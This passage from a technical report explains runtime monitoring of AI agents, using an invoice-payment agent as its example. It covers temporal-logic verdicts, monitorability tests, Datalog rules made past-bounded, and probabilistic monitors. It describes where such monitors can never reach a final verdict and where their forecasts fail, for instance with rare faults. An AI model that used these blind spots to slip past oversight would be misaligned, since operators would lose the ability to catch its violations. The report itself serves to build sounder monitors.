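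The other version comes from business-process monitoring, where software follows cases such as orders or insurance claims through a company. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, start from the same four values but consider only finite continuations, because each case is expected to end. They call a rule temporarily or permanently satisfied, or temporarily or permanently violated. In the notation used for Datalog above:

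| Verdict on invoice x | On the prefix | Under later events |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently violated | x ∈ V(F) | x ∈ V(F ∪ G) for every admissible G |
| Temporarily violated | x ∈ V(F) | x ∉ V(F ∪ G) for some admissible G |
| Temporarily satisfied | x ∉ V(F) | x ∈ V(F ∪ G) for some admissible G |
| Permanently satisfied | x ∉ V(F) | x ∉ V(F ∪ G) for every admissible G |

Exactly one row applies at any time. The permanent verdicts are final, and the temporary ones are provisional. The middle column is the Datalog engine's output on the current prefix, so a team that already runs P1 to P3 after every event has that result but still has to work out whether it can change.

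Some rules never take all four values. A violation of the rule against paying twice is immediately permanent, so while the run continues, the rule is either temporarily satisfied or permanently violated for each invoice. LTL3's three values are enough for a monitor with only such rules, because "inconclusive" always means that no violation has occurred yet.

The distinction also lets people write rules about verdicts. De Giacomo and colleagues call these *metaconstraints*. One kind, a compensation rule, takes effect when another rule becomes permanently violated. For example, an accounting department could require the agent to report a payment to the auditors once the payment permanently violates P3. With a two-valued monitor, this requirement would have applied to B at event 4, two events before the manager approved it.

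### Why the end of the run matters

For agents whose runs end, the finite-trace verdicts are the better choice. The table shows invoice B under P2. (The agent never files a receipt for B.)

| Events | Two values | LTL3 | RV-LTL | Finite-trace verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | No violation | Inconclusive | Presumably true | Temporarily satisfied |
| 4 to 7 | Violation | Inconclusive | Presumably false | Temporarily violated |
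| 8 | Violation | Inconclusive | Presumably false | Permanently violated |

The run ends at event 8 without a receipt, so the verdict should be final. LTL3 and RV-LTL still allow for a later receipt, because their semantics are defined over infinite continuations of every prefix. An engineer can rule out a later receipt by specifying that only idle steps may follow the end event, but must add this constraint to the model by hand.

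P3 is a rule about the last state of a run, which causes a deeper problem on an infinite trace. A manager could approve an invoice, revoke the approval, approve it again and so on for ever, like the flashing light. Such a trace has no last state, so whether an approval stands at the end has no answer. It does have an answer in a run that ends.

Assuming that a run continues forever can also produce a "true" verdict that turns out to be wrong for an agent run. For example, every infinite continuation satisfies the rule that another event must follow the current one, so LTL3 and RV-LTL report "true" immediately. Bauer and colleagues intend this result because they have in mind a trace that keeps growing. But an agent can crash right after a payment or use up its budget, and then no further event occurs. Amjad and colleagues point out that when traces may be finite or infinite, another event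 is no longer guaranteed.

Amjad and colleagues nevertheless recommend infinite traces for monitoring. They argue that the system keeps running and only the observation is finite, so a logic of completed finite traces would treat an unfinished run as finished. This is a good reason to keep LTL3 for a server meant to run indefinitely, and a fair objection to reading a two-valued result on a prefix as the outcome. The objection does not apply to the permanent verdicts of De Giacomo and colleagues, which hold for every extension of the prefix. The temporary verdicts are computed as if the prefix were complete, but they can be read as showing whether the run would have broken the rule if it stopped now. That is useful to an operator because agent runs sometimes stop without warning.

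### P3 event by event

P3 is the hardest of the three policies to follow because its verdicts can change in both directions. For the invoice run, they are:

| Events | Invoice A | Invoice B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Temporarily satisfied | Temporarily satisfied |
| 4 and 5 | Temporarily satisfied | Temporarily violated |
| 6 | Temporarily satisfied | Temporarily satisfied |
| 7 | Temporarily violated | Temporarily satisfied |
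| 8 | Permanently violated | Permanently satisfied |

B is only temporarily satisfied at event 6, because the manager could still revoke the new approval. Under P1, which ignores revocations, the same event makes B permanently satisfied.

A is violated at event 7, when the manager revokes its approval, but a new approval at event 8 would have cleared A. The verdict at event 7 would be permanent only if no such approval were admissible, for example because the approval system locks an invoice after a revocation.

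A monitor can find these verdicts without trying extensions one by one. De Giacomo and colleagues translate a formula into a finite automaton, which is a set of states with an arrow for each possible event. A state is accepting if the trace so far satisfies the formula when the automaton is in that state. The translation also labels each state with one of the four verdicts. An accepting state is permanently satisfied if all states reachable from it are accepting, and temporarily satisfied otherwise. A non-accepting state is temporarily violated if an accepting state is reachable from it, and permanently violated otherwise.

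Earlier monitors used coloured automata without a proof that the colours were right. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that they are by writing a separate formula for each of the four verdicts and showing that the resulting automata have the same states and transitions. The automata differ only in which states are accepting, so one automaton can replace all four.

For a single invoice under P3, the states are few enough to list:

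| State of the invoice | P3 now | Can this change? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid, with or without a standing approval | Satisfied | Yes, by a payment without a standing approval | Temporarily satisfied |
| Paid, with a standing approval | Satisfied | Yes, by a revocation | Temporarily satisfied |
| Paid, without a standing approval | Violated | Yes, by a new approval | Temporarily violated |
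| Run ended, P3 satisfied | Satisfied | No | Permanently satisfied |
| Run ended, P3 violated | Violated | No | Permanently violated |

The automaton needs two states for the first row because it has to track whether the invoice is approved when the payment comes. The monitor keeps one copy of the automaton for each invoice. At each event, it follows an arrow and reads the colour of the state it reaches. If the approval system locks invoices after a revocation, the automaton gets an extra state for a paid invoice with a revoked approval. That state is coloured "permanently violated" because no satisfied state is reachable from it.

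Bauer and colleagues build their LTL3 monitors in a similar way, from one automaton for the formula and another for its negation. The monitor's size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but their software avoids the second exponential step by building each state only when the trace reaches it. Rules about a single invoice are usually short, so both constructions should be practical for policies like P3.

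### Why truth tables are not enough

A monitor can't always get the right verdict by labeling each condition "true", "false" or "inconclusive" and combining the labels with a truth table, even for "or". Let p mean "someone approves B before the run ends". After event 4, p and "not p" are both inconclusive, yet "p or not p" is true whatever happens. Now let q mean "the agent files a receipt for B". Then q is also inconclusive, and so is "p or q". A truth table can't give both results, because both inputs are "inconclusive" in each case.

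Adding a fourth value does not help. Suppose that the company has frozen payments to some suppliers and marked their invoices before the run. An engineer writes one line for payments without approval and one for payments that somebody approved despite the freeze, perhaps because different departments handle the two cases:

```
violation(X) :- pay(I, X), frozen(X), not approved(X).
violation(X) :- pay(I, X), frozen(X), approved(X).
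```

When the agent pays a frozen invoice that nobody has approved, the condition in the first line holds and the condition in the second does not. A later approval would reverse both, so the first line is temporarily violated and the second is temporarily satisfied. The two lines together are permanently violated, because somebody either approves the invoice later or does not, and one of the conditions holds in each case.

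If the second line had filed(X) instead of approved(X), the separate verdicts at this moment would be the same, but the violation would be temporary, since an approval without a receipt would clear it. So the monitor has to evaluate the whole rule, as in the definitions with V(F ∪ G).

Bauer and colleagues concluded from the example "p or not p" that LTL3 has no inductive definition, meaning one that builds the meaning of a formula from the meanings of its parts. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024), in *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations*, showed that this holds only if the meaning of each part is a single truth value. Their definition, which the 2026 paper develops further, uses sets of traces instead.

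It relies on *definitive prefixes*. A prefix is definitive for a set of infinite traces if all its infinite continuations belong to the set. For the set of traces in which someone approves B, the definitive prefixes are those that already contain the approval. Each formula has two sets of infinite traces and their definitive prefixes. One contains all those that suffice to confirm the formula, and the other contains all those that suffice to refute it. A prefix in neither set is inconclusive.

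The sets for a compound formula come from those of its parts:

| Formula | Confirming set | Refuting set |
|---|---|---|
| not φ | refuting(φ) | confirming(φ) |
| φ and ψ | confirming(φ) ∩ confirming(ψ) | refuting(φ) ⊎ refuting(ψ) |
| φ or ψ | confirming(φ) ⊎ confirming(ψ) | refuting(φ) ∩ refuting(ψ) |

The *definitive union*, written ⊎, joins two sets and then adds every prefix whose infinite continuations all lie in the joined set, even if some are in one of the original sets and some in the other. The clauses for "next" and "until" work by adding one event to the front of the traces in a set.

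After event 4, the prefix confirms neither half of the formula "B is eventually approved, or B is never approved", because it contains no approval and one may still come. An ordinary union would therefore leave the prefix out. The definitive union adds it, because every infinite continuation either contains an approval or does not, and so lies in the joined set. For "B is eventually approved, or its receipt is eventually filed", the definitive union leaves the prefix out, because some continuations contain neither event.

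Amjad and colleagues prove that this definition agrees with the original LTL3 for every formula and every finite prefix. They also prove that the sets for LTL3 and ordinary LTL determine each other, so LTL3 is LTL presented in more detail rather than a separate logic. Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified all of this in more than 2,900 lines of proof script.

The sets are usually infinite, so a working monitor needs a finite method, such as *formula progression*, which Amjad and colleagues analyse. After each event, the monitor rewrites the formula into what the rest of the trace must satisfy. Once the approval of B arrives, "eventually approve B" becomes an expression that simplifies to "true". The method matches LTL3 exactly if the monitor detects every formula that is always true or always false, which can take a lot of computation. Simplifiers that do less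 computation miss some of these formulas. For example, they may reduce "a at the next event, or not a at the next event" to "true" only after that event has happened.

A monitor with a simplifier that uses little computation may therefore report a final verdict late, but it does not report a false one. Monitors for Datalog rules should err in the same direction and call a verdict provisional until something proves it final, so that they never have to retract a final verdict. An even negation count for every recorded relation proves that a violation is final. In the frozen-supplier rule, "approve" has both an odd and an even path, so a monitor that relies on the count would overcautiously call the violation provisional until the run ends.

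### "Undefined" is not "inconclusive"

Some Datalog engines have a separate third value, "undefined", which is unrelated to future events. These engines use the *well-founded semantics*, which gives every program with negation exactly one result, even if the program has no stratification, but leaves some facts undefined. A fact is undefined when it depends on its own negation and nothing else in the program settles it. The earlier rules for "hold" and "release" have this problem because each negates the other. After event 1, the engine marks hold(A) and release(A) as undefined. They are still undefined after event 8, when the record is complete, because they result from the cycle between the rules and not from a missing event.

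Stratified programs never produce an undefined fact. For P1 after event 4, an engine with the well-founded semantics derives violation(B) as true, although a later approval will remove it. A team that switches to such an engine hoping for an "inconclusive" value on unfinished runs will get the same premature violations as before. If "undefined" appears in a monitor's output, the rule writer should look for a cycle through "not", because waiting for more events will not remove the cycle.

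### Uncertainty about the evidence

A recent monitor for AI agents gives the four values of RV-LTL a different meaning. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) study agents that plan casualty evacuations and supply convoys in simulation. They split each policy clause into a spatial, a temporal and a textual part and check each separately. For example, a medical aircraft must not cross the front line under its protective marking while carrying ammunition. In one scenario, the cargo field contains only the word "cargo", and the ammunition appears in the free text of the manifest.

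The textual part searches such passages for words from a fixed list. A match is weak evidence, so it leads to "presumably violated", never "violated". The monitor then takes the worst verdict among the parts. From best to worst, the verdicts are satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated and violated. "Presumably" here means that a heuristic made the judgement, not that a later event could reverse it.

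Kekatos and colleagues argue that their monitor's verdicts do not depend on how a run continues. Each of their clauses either concerns the past, such as whether a flight had clearance before launch, or describes the current state of the simulated world. The monitor can decide both kinds at the current event, and no later event changes what was true then. The argument is sound as long as each verdict applies only to the event at which it was made. A casualty record may be in a forbidden place at one event and back in a permitted one at the next, but the earlier verdict remains correct for the earlier event. If someone removed the event numbers and read the latest value as a verdict on the whole run, that verdict could reverse as the run continued.

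Their framework cannot express a duty such as "the casualty must reach a surgical facility". They say that if it could, the verdict would depend on later events, and a single scale of four values would no longer be enough. The monitor would need separate values for the rule's status and for confidence in the evidence.

An accounting agent can easily need both. The examples below concern invoice B, and in some of them a program has to guess from the text of a message whether an approval or a payment took place:

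| | Evidence from a structured record | Evidence from a guess about text |
|---|---|---|
| No later event can change the verdict | P1 satisfied: the approval system recorded an approval | P1 satisfied: a keyword search found what looks like an approval in an email |
| A later event can change the verdict | P2 violated: the payment tool recorded a payment, and there is no receipt yet | P2 violated: a bank message seems to confirm a payment, and there is no receipt yet |

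An operator who doubts the email in the top right cell has to open and read it, because the rest of the run will not make the keyword search more reliable. In the bottom left cell there is nothing to double-check, so the operator can only wait for the receipt or ask the agent to file it. If a dashboard labelled both cells "presumably", the operator would not know which to do.

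## Checking whether a rule can be decided during a run

For some rules, no event during the run can produce a final verdict, so a monitor will report "inconclusive" for as long as it runs. A team can find such rules before deploying them by testing whether each rule is *monitorable*, meaning that a final verdict stays possible whatever has happened so far.

### Good, bad and ugly prefixes

A prefix is *good* for a rule if every complete run that starts with it satisfies the rule, and *bad* if every such run violates the rule. It is *ugly* if it is neither good nor bad and no further events can make it either one. The term *ugly* comes from Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart.

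For the rule against paying twice, a second payment of invoice A makes the prefix bad. For P1 and invoice B, the approval at event 6 makes the prefix good. The prefix that ends at event 4 is neither good nor bad, but it isn't ugly, because a later approval can still make the verdict final.

Ugly prefixes are a problem of runs that never end. In an example adapted from Amjad and colleagues, an agent that looks after a mailbox indefinitely must either ask its owner for consent in its first event or keep sending status reports forever. If the first event is the request for consent, the prefix is good. Otherwise the verdict depends on whether the reports ever stop for good, which no finite record can show, so every later prefix is ugly and the operator may as well switch off the monitor for this rule.

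Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks introduced monitorability in 2006. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues point out in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) that the original definition applies to a rule together with a prefix, and requires some extension of that prefix to be good or bad. Most later authors call a rule monitorable if this holds for every prefix, so a single ugly prefix disqualifies it. This report uses that meaning. A rule is *weakly monitorable* if at least one prefix isn't ugly, which Aceto and colleagues think is closer to what Pnueli and Zaks intended.

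The mailbox rule is weakly monitorable but not monitorable. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) objects to weak monitorability because it guarantees nothing about the monitor a team ends up with. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) is more lenient and suggests that a rule may be worth monitoring if a few prefixes aren't ugly. That seems right for the mailbox rule, since after one event the monitor either has a final verdict or is of no further use.

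For a rule with a finite automaton, like those in the previous section, the test is a short search:

```
settled := all states with a permanent verdict
repeat until nothing changes:
    add every state that has an arrow to a settled state
ugly := reachable states outside settled
```

The rule is monitorable if every reachable state can lead to a permanent one. For P1 on an endless run, a single invoice can be untouched, paid without approval, or approved. Only "approved" is permanent, but an approval leads there from both other states, so P1 is monitorable. For P3 on an endless run, the manager can always revoke or approve again, so no state is permanent and P3 is not monitorable.

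Building the automaton takes the most computation. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) give the complexity as PSPACE-complete for rules written as Büchi automata, which read infinite traces. For LTL formulas, the known upper bound is exponential memory. Rules about a single invoice have only a few states, so the amount of computation should rarely matter for them.

### Safety and guarantee rules

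Many rules pass this check without any search, including all safety rules and guarantee rules. A rule is a *safety rule* if every run that breaks it has a bad prefix, as with the rule against paying twice. A rule is a *guarantee rule* if every run that fulfils it has a good prefix, as with "the agent opens the contract at least once".

Safety rules are monitorable because a final verdict is still possible after any prefix. If all continuations of the prefix satisfy the rule, the prefix is already good. If some continuation violates the rule, the violation shows after finitely many events, and the prefix ending there is bad. The proof for guarantee rules is the same with "good" and "bad" exchanged. Amjad and colleagues also prove that combining finitely many monitorable rules with "and", "or" and "not" gives another monitorable rule.

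P1 for invoice B is such a combination. It holds if the agent never pays B, which is a safety rule, or if someone eventually approves B, which is a guarantee rule. P1 itself is not a safety rule, because a run in which the agent pays B and nobody ever approves it violates P1 but has no bad prefix. It is also not a guarantee rule, because a run in which nobody ever pays or approves B satisfies P1 but has no good prefix.

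Passing the test can therefore mean less than a team expects. On an endless run, P1's only possible final verdict for B is a clean one. A team that wants to catch unapproved payments should also check whether the rule has any bad prefix. *AgentLTL* sorts its constraints by this condition. Those with a bad prefix can block tool calls during the run, and the rest are checked only after the run ends.

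Even when a rule has a bad prefix, some violations of it may not be certain until the run ends. *AgentLTL* includes a branching constraint that requires one tool and forbids another. Calling the forbidden tool violates the constraint immediately and permanently. An agent that calls neither tool also violates it, but this becomes certain only at the end of the run.

*On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) objects that Pnueli and Zaks's definition ensures that a verdict is possible, but not that a monitor will reach one. The paper instead requires a monitor that detects either every violation or every satisfaction of a rule. For rules without time limits, Aceto and colleagues show that exactly the safety and guarantee rules meet this standard; P1 does not meet it.

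### A duty that stays open for ever

The rule "every payment is eventually followed by a receipt" fails the test completely on endless runs. After events 1 to 4 of the invoice run, the agent has paid A and B but filed no receipts. It could file both receipts and then idle for ever, which would satisfy the rule, or idle for ever without filing them, which would violate it. This prefix is therefore neither good nor bad.

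Filing the receipts does not help. Once both are in the record, the agent could idle for ever and satisfy the rule, or pay a new invoice C, idle for ever and violate it. The same two continuations exist for any prefix u:

```
u, all missing receipts, idle for ever          rule satisfied
u, payment of a new invoice, idle for ever      rule violated
```

No prefix is good or bad, so no prefix has a good or bad extension, and all of them are ugly.

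Amjad and colleagues give this proof for requests and acknowledgements and conclude that no runtime monitor will ever be useful for such a rule. That goes too far, because an accountant can use a provisional verdict that B's receipt is missing, even though there is no point in waiting for a final one.

Rules that can never be decided during a run are common. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) cites Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, who checked 97 formulas from a collection of typical software specifications and found that a three-valued monitor always reports "inconclusive" for 43 of them.

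### One invoice and all invoices

P2 is easier to settle for a single invoice than for a run with no limit on the number of invoices, because a filed receipt permanently satisfies P2 for that invoice. If the payment tool accepts only invoices A and B, P2 for the whole run combines two monitorable rules with "and", and it is permanently satisfied once both receipts are filed.

This no longer works with infinitely many rules. Amjad and colleagues use a family of rules that amounts to "the agent files at least one receipt", "at least two", "at least three" and so on. Each is monitorable because enough further receipts will always satisfy it. Together they require infinitely many receipts, which no prefix can confirm or refute.

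One final violation makes the statement "no invoice is in violation" permanently false. If invoices A and B have final clean results, the statement could still become false, because the agent may pay invoice C without approval.

Rules about all items of a kind also limit what any monitor can recognise. *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (Bauer, Küster and Vegliach, 2013) studies a temporal logic that can quantify over data and shows that monitoring it completely is undecidable. The paper's monitor is sound, so its final verdicts are correct, but it may miss some that a complete monitor would give.

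### Runs that end and runs that do not

Most agent runs end, and if the record includes the end, every rule has a final verdict at the last event. All rules are then monitorable, and Aceto and colleagues remark that whether a rule is monitorable becomes a much less interesting question. The important question is how early the verdict can come. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014), a technical report on finite traces, describes the monitor's task as reporting a violation or satisfaction as early as possible.

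The smallest number of events before a verdict can become final is the number of arrows in the automaton from the current state to the nearest permanent one. When the agent has paid B without approval, P1 is one event away from a final verdict, because an approval is enough. P3 is also one event away, but only the end of the run can make its verdict final.

The longest wait for a permanent verdict depends on whether the automaton can loop through states without one. If it can, the rule can stay open until the run ends. P1 has such a loop because events about other invoices do not change B's state.

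In *Time for Timed Monitorability*, Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues (2025) do a similar calculation for rules with real-time limits, computing how many events and how much time must pass before a verdict is possible. Their method needs a deterministic automaton. For nondeterministic timed Büchi automata, even monitorability is undecidable.

All this assumes that the monitor can detect the end of a run. Aceto and colleagues also consider runs that may stop at any point without notice. Such a run may stop before its first event, so a monitor that decides every run must reach a verdict from an empty record. Since all runs begin with an empty record and the verdict is final, it has to be right for all of them. Only trivial rules, which every run satisfies or every run violates, can be decided on every run in this setting. An agent that crashes without an end event creates this problem, so the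 surrounding software, rather than the agent, should record the end.

Some agents run with no natural end, such as one that answers a support inbox. Safety rules work equally well for these agents, because violations show during the run. For other rules, the team can divide the work into tasks with closing events or attach deadlines to duties, which a later section covers. A rule such as "the agent sends a greeting within its first ten events" gets a verdict by event 10 even if the run never ends. Amjad and colleagues call rules that are decided on every endless run *strongly monitorable* and prove that these are exactly the rules that are both safety and guarantee rules.

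### What knowledge of the system adds

So far, any sequence of events has counted as a possible continuation, but a real system can produce only some of them. Bollig therefore defines monitorability for a rule and a system together. A rule is monitorable for a system if, from every prefix the system can produce, it can also produce an extension that settles whether the run satisfies the rule.

In one of Bollig's examples, a system emits ordinary events until a single special event occurs, either r or an error e, and then emits only ordinary events. The rule is that no error ever occurs. A monitor that knows the system behaves this way can report "true" as soon as it sees r, because e can no longer occur. Without that knowledge, it could never confirm the rule, because an error might always come next.

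The same reasoning applies to P1. Suppose the operator has removed the approval tool and no other route to an approval exists. Then no admissible extension contains an approval of B, and B's violation is final at event 4. If the operator removes the tool later in the run, the violation becomes final at that moment. In either case, the violation isn't final if somebody can reinstall the tool.

Knowledge of the system can also let a monitor detect events it cannot observe directly. Bollig describes systems in which an error is invisible but always leads to a visible signal later. Once the signal appears, the monitor can conclude that the error happened. In one system, the signal comes two steps after the error. In another, the signal is also guaranteed, but it can take any number of steps, so there is no limit on how long the verdict takes.

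However, more knowledge does not always help. Ruling out continuations can never undo a final verdict, but it can remove the event that would have led to one. Suppose an endless agent must keep sending reports forever unless an operator cancels the requirement. The rule is monitorable because a cancellation is always possible and would settle it. If the team removes the cancel button, only the demand for endless reports is left, and every prefix is ugly. Aceto and colleagues give another example, a rule that is monitorable when two actions exist but not when only one does. A team should therefore repeat the test whenever it changes the agent's tools.

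### When typical agent rules are decided

The table applies these ideas to nine rules. The authentication rule comes from *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), and the citation rule comes from *AgentLTL*. The alarm rule follows an example in *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking. Rules about invoices refer to one invoice. The entries are for runs with a recorded end; for an endless run, "only at the end" becomes "never".

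| Rule | When a violation is final | When a clean result is final |
|---|---|---|
| No payment above 10,000 dollars | At the action | Only at the end |
| The agent authenticates before it accesses data | At the action | At the authentication |
| No invoice is paid twice | At the action | Only at the end |
| An alarm follows each failed check within five events | At a later event, the fifth after the check | Only at the end |
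| The agent opens the contract at least once | Only at the end | At the action |
| Every search is eventually followed by a citation | Only at the end | Only at the end |
| P1: a paid invoice has an approval | Only at the end | At the approval |
| P3: a paid invoice has a standing approval | Only at the end | Only at the end |
| A paid invoice has exactly one approval | At the second approval, or only at the end if there is none | Only at the end |

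On an endless run, the citation rule and P3 never get a final verdict. P1 and the contract rule can get a final verdict of clean, but never one of violation.

A blocking monitor works best on the first three rules, because it can stop the offending call. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. This matches the rules in the upper part of the table. Those in the lower part need a different formulation, a deadline or more time before a verdict.

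A rule can be decidable at an event and still be hard to write down. *SoK*'s example is a limit on the rate of false alarms over a rolling window. The record contains all the numbers when the window closes, but the usual logic of past events has no arithmetic for rates. Plain Datalog has none either, so an engine would need an extension for counting.

### Predicting a verdict that never becomes final

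For rules that stay undecided on endless runs, Fischer proposes replacing "inconclusive" with a prediction and a confidence score. The system has to be a finite *Markov chain*, which means it moves between finitely many states and the probabilities of the next move depend only on the current state. The monitor isn't given the chain or its size. It observes which states the run visits and is given p_min, a lower bound on the probability of every possible move.

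The monitor combines each system state with the state of an automaton for the rule and builds a map of the combined states and moves seen so far. When the current state has appeared before, it belongs to a group of states on the map that the run can keep circulating through. The monitor assumes that the map is complete and that the run will stay in this group forever. The rule then holds with probability 1 or 0, so the monitor predicts "true" or "false". Fischer proves that the Markov chain on this map, with probabilities taken from the observed frequencies, makes the observed run more likely than any chain that differs on the states the run can reach. If the current state is new, there is no loop on which to base a prediction, so the monitor reports "?" unless the rule is already settled.

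Suppose an agent repeatedly waits, pays an invoice and files the receipt. After one full round, the monitor predicts that every payment will be followed by a receipt. This prediction stays the same at each new payment because the loop on the map always leads from payment to receipt, whereas the RV-LTL verdict would change to "false" each time.

The prediction can be wrong only if the loop has an exit that the run has not taken yet. Such an exit would have a probability of at least p_min each time the run leaves the state in question. Let m be the number of times the run has left the least-visited state in the loop. The confidence score is

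```
(1 / (1 − p_min))^m
```

A score of 100 means the observed run is at least 100 times as likely under the monitor's map as under any chain in which the prediction could fail. The agent needs 44 rounds to reach that score if p_min is 0.1, and 459 rounds if p_min is 0.01.

Fischer proves that, with probability 1, the prediction eventually becomes correct and stays correct, while the score grows without limit. The proof does not bound how many events the prediction needs to settle. Until then it can change, so it is a provisional verdict. The score is not the probability that the prediction is correct. Computing that probability would require knowing how likely each possible system was beforehand, and Fischer rejects assigning such likelihoods to systems that were designed rather than drawn at random.

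Fischer's experiment used artificial chains, not AI agents. It compared two methods of estimating the share of runs that satisfy a rule, when the true share was about 58 percent. One method cut 100 runs off at the same length. The other followed each run until the score reached 100, and stopped sampling once it had used the same total number of steps as the first. With small loops, the second method approached the true share much faster. With large loops, each run took so many steps that the second method covered fewer runs and lost accuracy.

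The assumptions fit a language-model agent poorly. Its context grows with every event, so strictly it never returns to an earlier state. A monitor would have to group situations under labels such as "payment without receipt", and the agent's next move may depend on details that the label leaves out. Someone also has to guess p_min. Suppose the guess is 0.1, but the agent actually skips the receipt and gets stuck once in 1,000 rounds. After 44 rounds the monitor shows a score above 100, even though an agent with this fault would show no sign of it in 44 rounds about 96 percent of the time.

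Two monitors built for AI agents learn a Markov chain from earlier runs. *ProbGuard* (2025) estimates the probability that the current run will stay safe and raises an alert when that probability falls below a threshold. *SafetyDrift* (2026) tracks which data an agent has accessed, what it has been able to do and whether its actions are reversible. It detected 94.7 percent of violations, on average 3.7 steps ahead, with a false-positive rate of 11.8 percent. These forecasts are less reliable when the current run differs from the earlier ones. When violations are rare, most warnings can be false. For example, if *SafetyDrift*'s rates applied to whole runs and one run in 100 led to a violation, only about one warning in 13 would be correct.

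## Rewriting a rule so that its verdicts are final

A violation verdict under P1 or P3 can later be withdrawn. But if the company wants managers to approve an invoice *before* the agent pays it, the events up to and including the payment are enough to decide whether the payment is a violation. A rule is *past-bounded* if its verdict on each event depends only on that event and earlier ones. P1 and P3 both have past-bounded versions, but these change what counts as a violation, so the policy's owner has to agree to them.

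### Attaching the verdict to an event

The original P1 reports an invoice. With the payment's event number in the head, it reports a payment:

```
% before
approved(X)      :- approve(J, X).
violation(X)     :- pay(I, X), not approved(X).

% after
approved(X)      :- approve(J, X).
violation(I, X)  :- pay(I, X), not approved(X).
```

This change does not make any verdict final. If the team makes it in both P1 and P3 and replays the invoice run, the log reads:

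```
P1   payment 4 of B   new at 4   withdrawn at 6
P3   payment 4 of B   new at 4   withdrawn at 6
P3   payment 3 of A   new at 7
```

The problem is easier to see from the event numbers. In the last line, a verdict about event 3 first appears at event 7, so it must depend on something that happened after the payment.

Clean results need the event number too. Under P3, a clean result for an invoice can change until the run ends. But each payment happens only once, so if its verdict depends only on the past, a clean result for that payment is as final as a violation.

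### Looking only at earlier events

The next step is to count an approval only if its event number is lower than the payment's:

```
% before
approved(X)            :- approve(J, X).
violation(I, X)        :- pay(I, X), not approved(X).

% after
approved_before(X, I)  :- pay(I, X), approve(J, X), J < I.
violation(I, X)        :- pay(I, X), not approved_before(X, I).
```

The helper rule repeats pay(I, X) because Datalog needs a positive condition that gives I a value. On the invoice run, the engine now derives:

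| After event | approved_before | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A, 3 | none |
| 4 | A, 3 | payment 4 of B |
| 6 | A, 3 | payment 4 of B |
| 8 | A, 3 | payment 4 of B |

The approval of B at event 6 has no effect, because 6 is not lower than 4. The monitor can report payment 4 immediately and never has to retract the report.

A final verdict on one payment does not rule out another attempt. If the monitor had blocked payment 4, the agent could have requested the payment again after event 6, and the new request would have passed. Palumbo and colleagues observed this pattern when they tested FORGE on a group of agents that research drug side effects. Each new agent session needed its own approval before it could query a US Food and Drug Administration database. In 15 trials, the monitor blocked 40 queries made before approval. The agents then obtained the approvals, repeated the queries and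 answered the question correctly in every trial.

The negation count from the earlier section still flags the rewritten rule because "approve" still has an odd path. A reviewer can instead clear the rule by checking that every derived predicate carries an event number and that, in every rule, the number in the head is at least as high as the number in each condition. The second check passes if the head and the condition share a variable for the number, or if a comparison such as J < I guarantees the order.

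### Why the verdict cannot change

Suppose that the prefix ends at event n. As before, F stands for its facts and G for the facts that an extension adds, all of which have event numbers above n. The program is stratified and passes the two checks. Call the event number in a fact its date, so that approved_before(B, 4) has the date 4. If a helper predicate carries several event numbers, the rule writer picks one as the date. The claim is:

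```
for every fact p with a date of at most n:
    F derives p   if and only if   F ∪ G derives p
```

The proof is by induction on the levels of the program. The claim holds for recorded facts because every fact in G has a later date.

Now assume that the claim holds for all levels below level k, and take a rule on level k whose head has date i, where i is at most n. None of its conditions is dated later than i, so none is dated later than n. Its negated conditions are all on lower levels, so F and F ∪ G agree on them by assumption, and they also agree on any positive conditions on lower levels.

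If the rules on level k are recursive, some positive conditions are on level k itself, and these need a second induction, over the engine's passes. Before the first pass, neither computation has any facts on level k. If both have the same facts dated up to n after some pass, the same conditions are true in the next pass, which adds the same heads dated up to n. The two computations therefore have the same facts dated up to n when they reach their fixpoints, and the claim holds for level k.

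The last level contains "violation", so the verdict on any event up to n is the same on every extension.

The proof relies on events arriving in order. Facts without an event number, such as the list of managers, must be in place before the run starts, and the rule writer can then treat them as dated 0. The earlier rule that demanded a receipt in the next event fails the check.

Replaying a run quickly tests for the same property. Under a past-bounded rule, every violation that is new at event n must be numbered n. The line "payment 3 of A, new at 7" fails this test because the numbers differ, even though the monitor never withdrew that violation.

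*Efficient Temporal Datalog Materialisation for Composite Event Recognition* (Mantenoglou, 2026) describes a similar class of rules for detecting patterns in event streams. A rule that draws a conclusion about time T may use only facts from time T or earlier. This excludes the earlier wind-turbine rule, which backdated malfunctions. The language allows some rules that ordinary stratification rejects, such as "send a reminder now if there was no reminder at the previous step". "Reminder" depends on its own negation, but always at an earlier time, so an engine can work through the times in order. Checking a program for this property takes polynomial time.

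### Conditions that can be withdrawn

P3 needs more than a comparison between approval and payment, because a manager may have revoked the approval in the meantime. The rewritten rule tests whether a revocation fell between the two:

```
% before
revoked(J, X)             :- approve(J, X), revoke(K, X), J < K.
standing(X)               :- approve(J, X), not revoked(J, X).
violation(X)              :- pay(I, X), not standing(X).

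% after
revoked_between(J, I, X)  :- approve(J, X), revoke(K, X), pay(I, X),
                             J < K, K < I.
standing_at(I, X)         :- pay(I, X), approve(J, X), J < I,
                             not revoked_between(J, I, X).
violation(I, X)           :- pay(I, X), not standing_at(I, X).
```

The manager approved A at event 2 and the agent paid it at event 3. The revocation at event 7 does not lie between them, so payment 3 is permanently clean. Payment 4 has no earlier approval, so it is permanently a violation.

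The helper has to include the approval J as well as the payment. Suppose a manager approves invoice C at event 9, revokes the approval at event 10 and approves C again at event 11, and the agent pays at event 12. The revocation cancels the approval from event 9 but not the one from event 11, so the payment is fine. If the rule writer left out J and tested only for a revocation before the payment, event 10 would permanently block payment of C.

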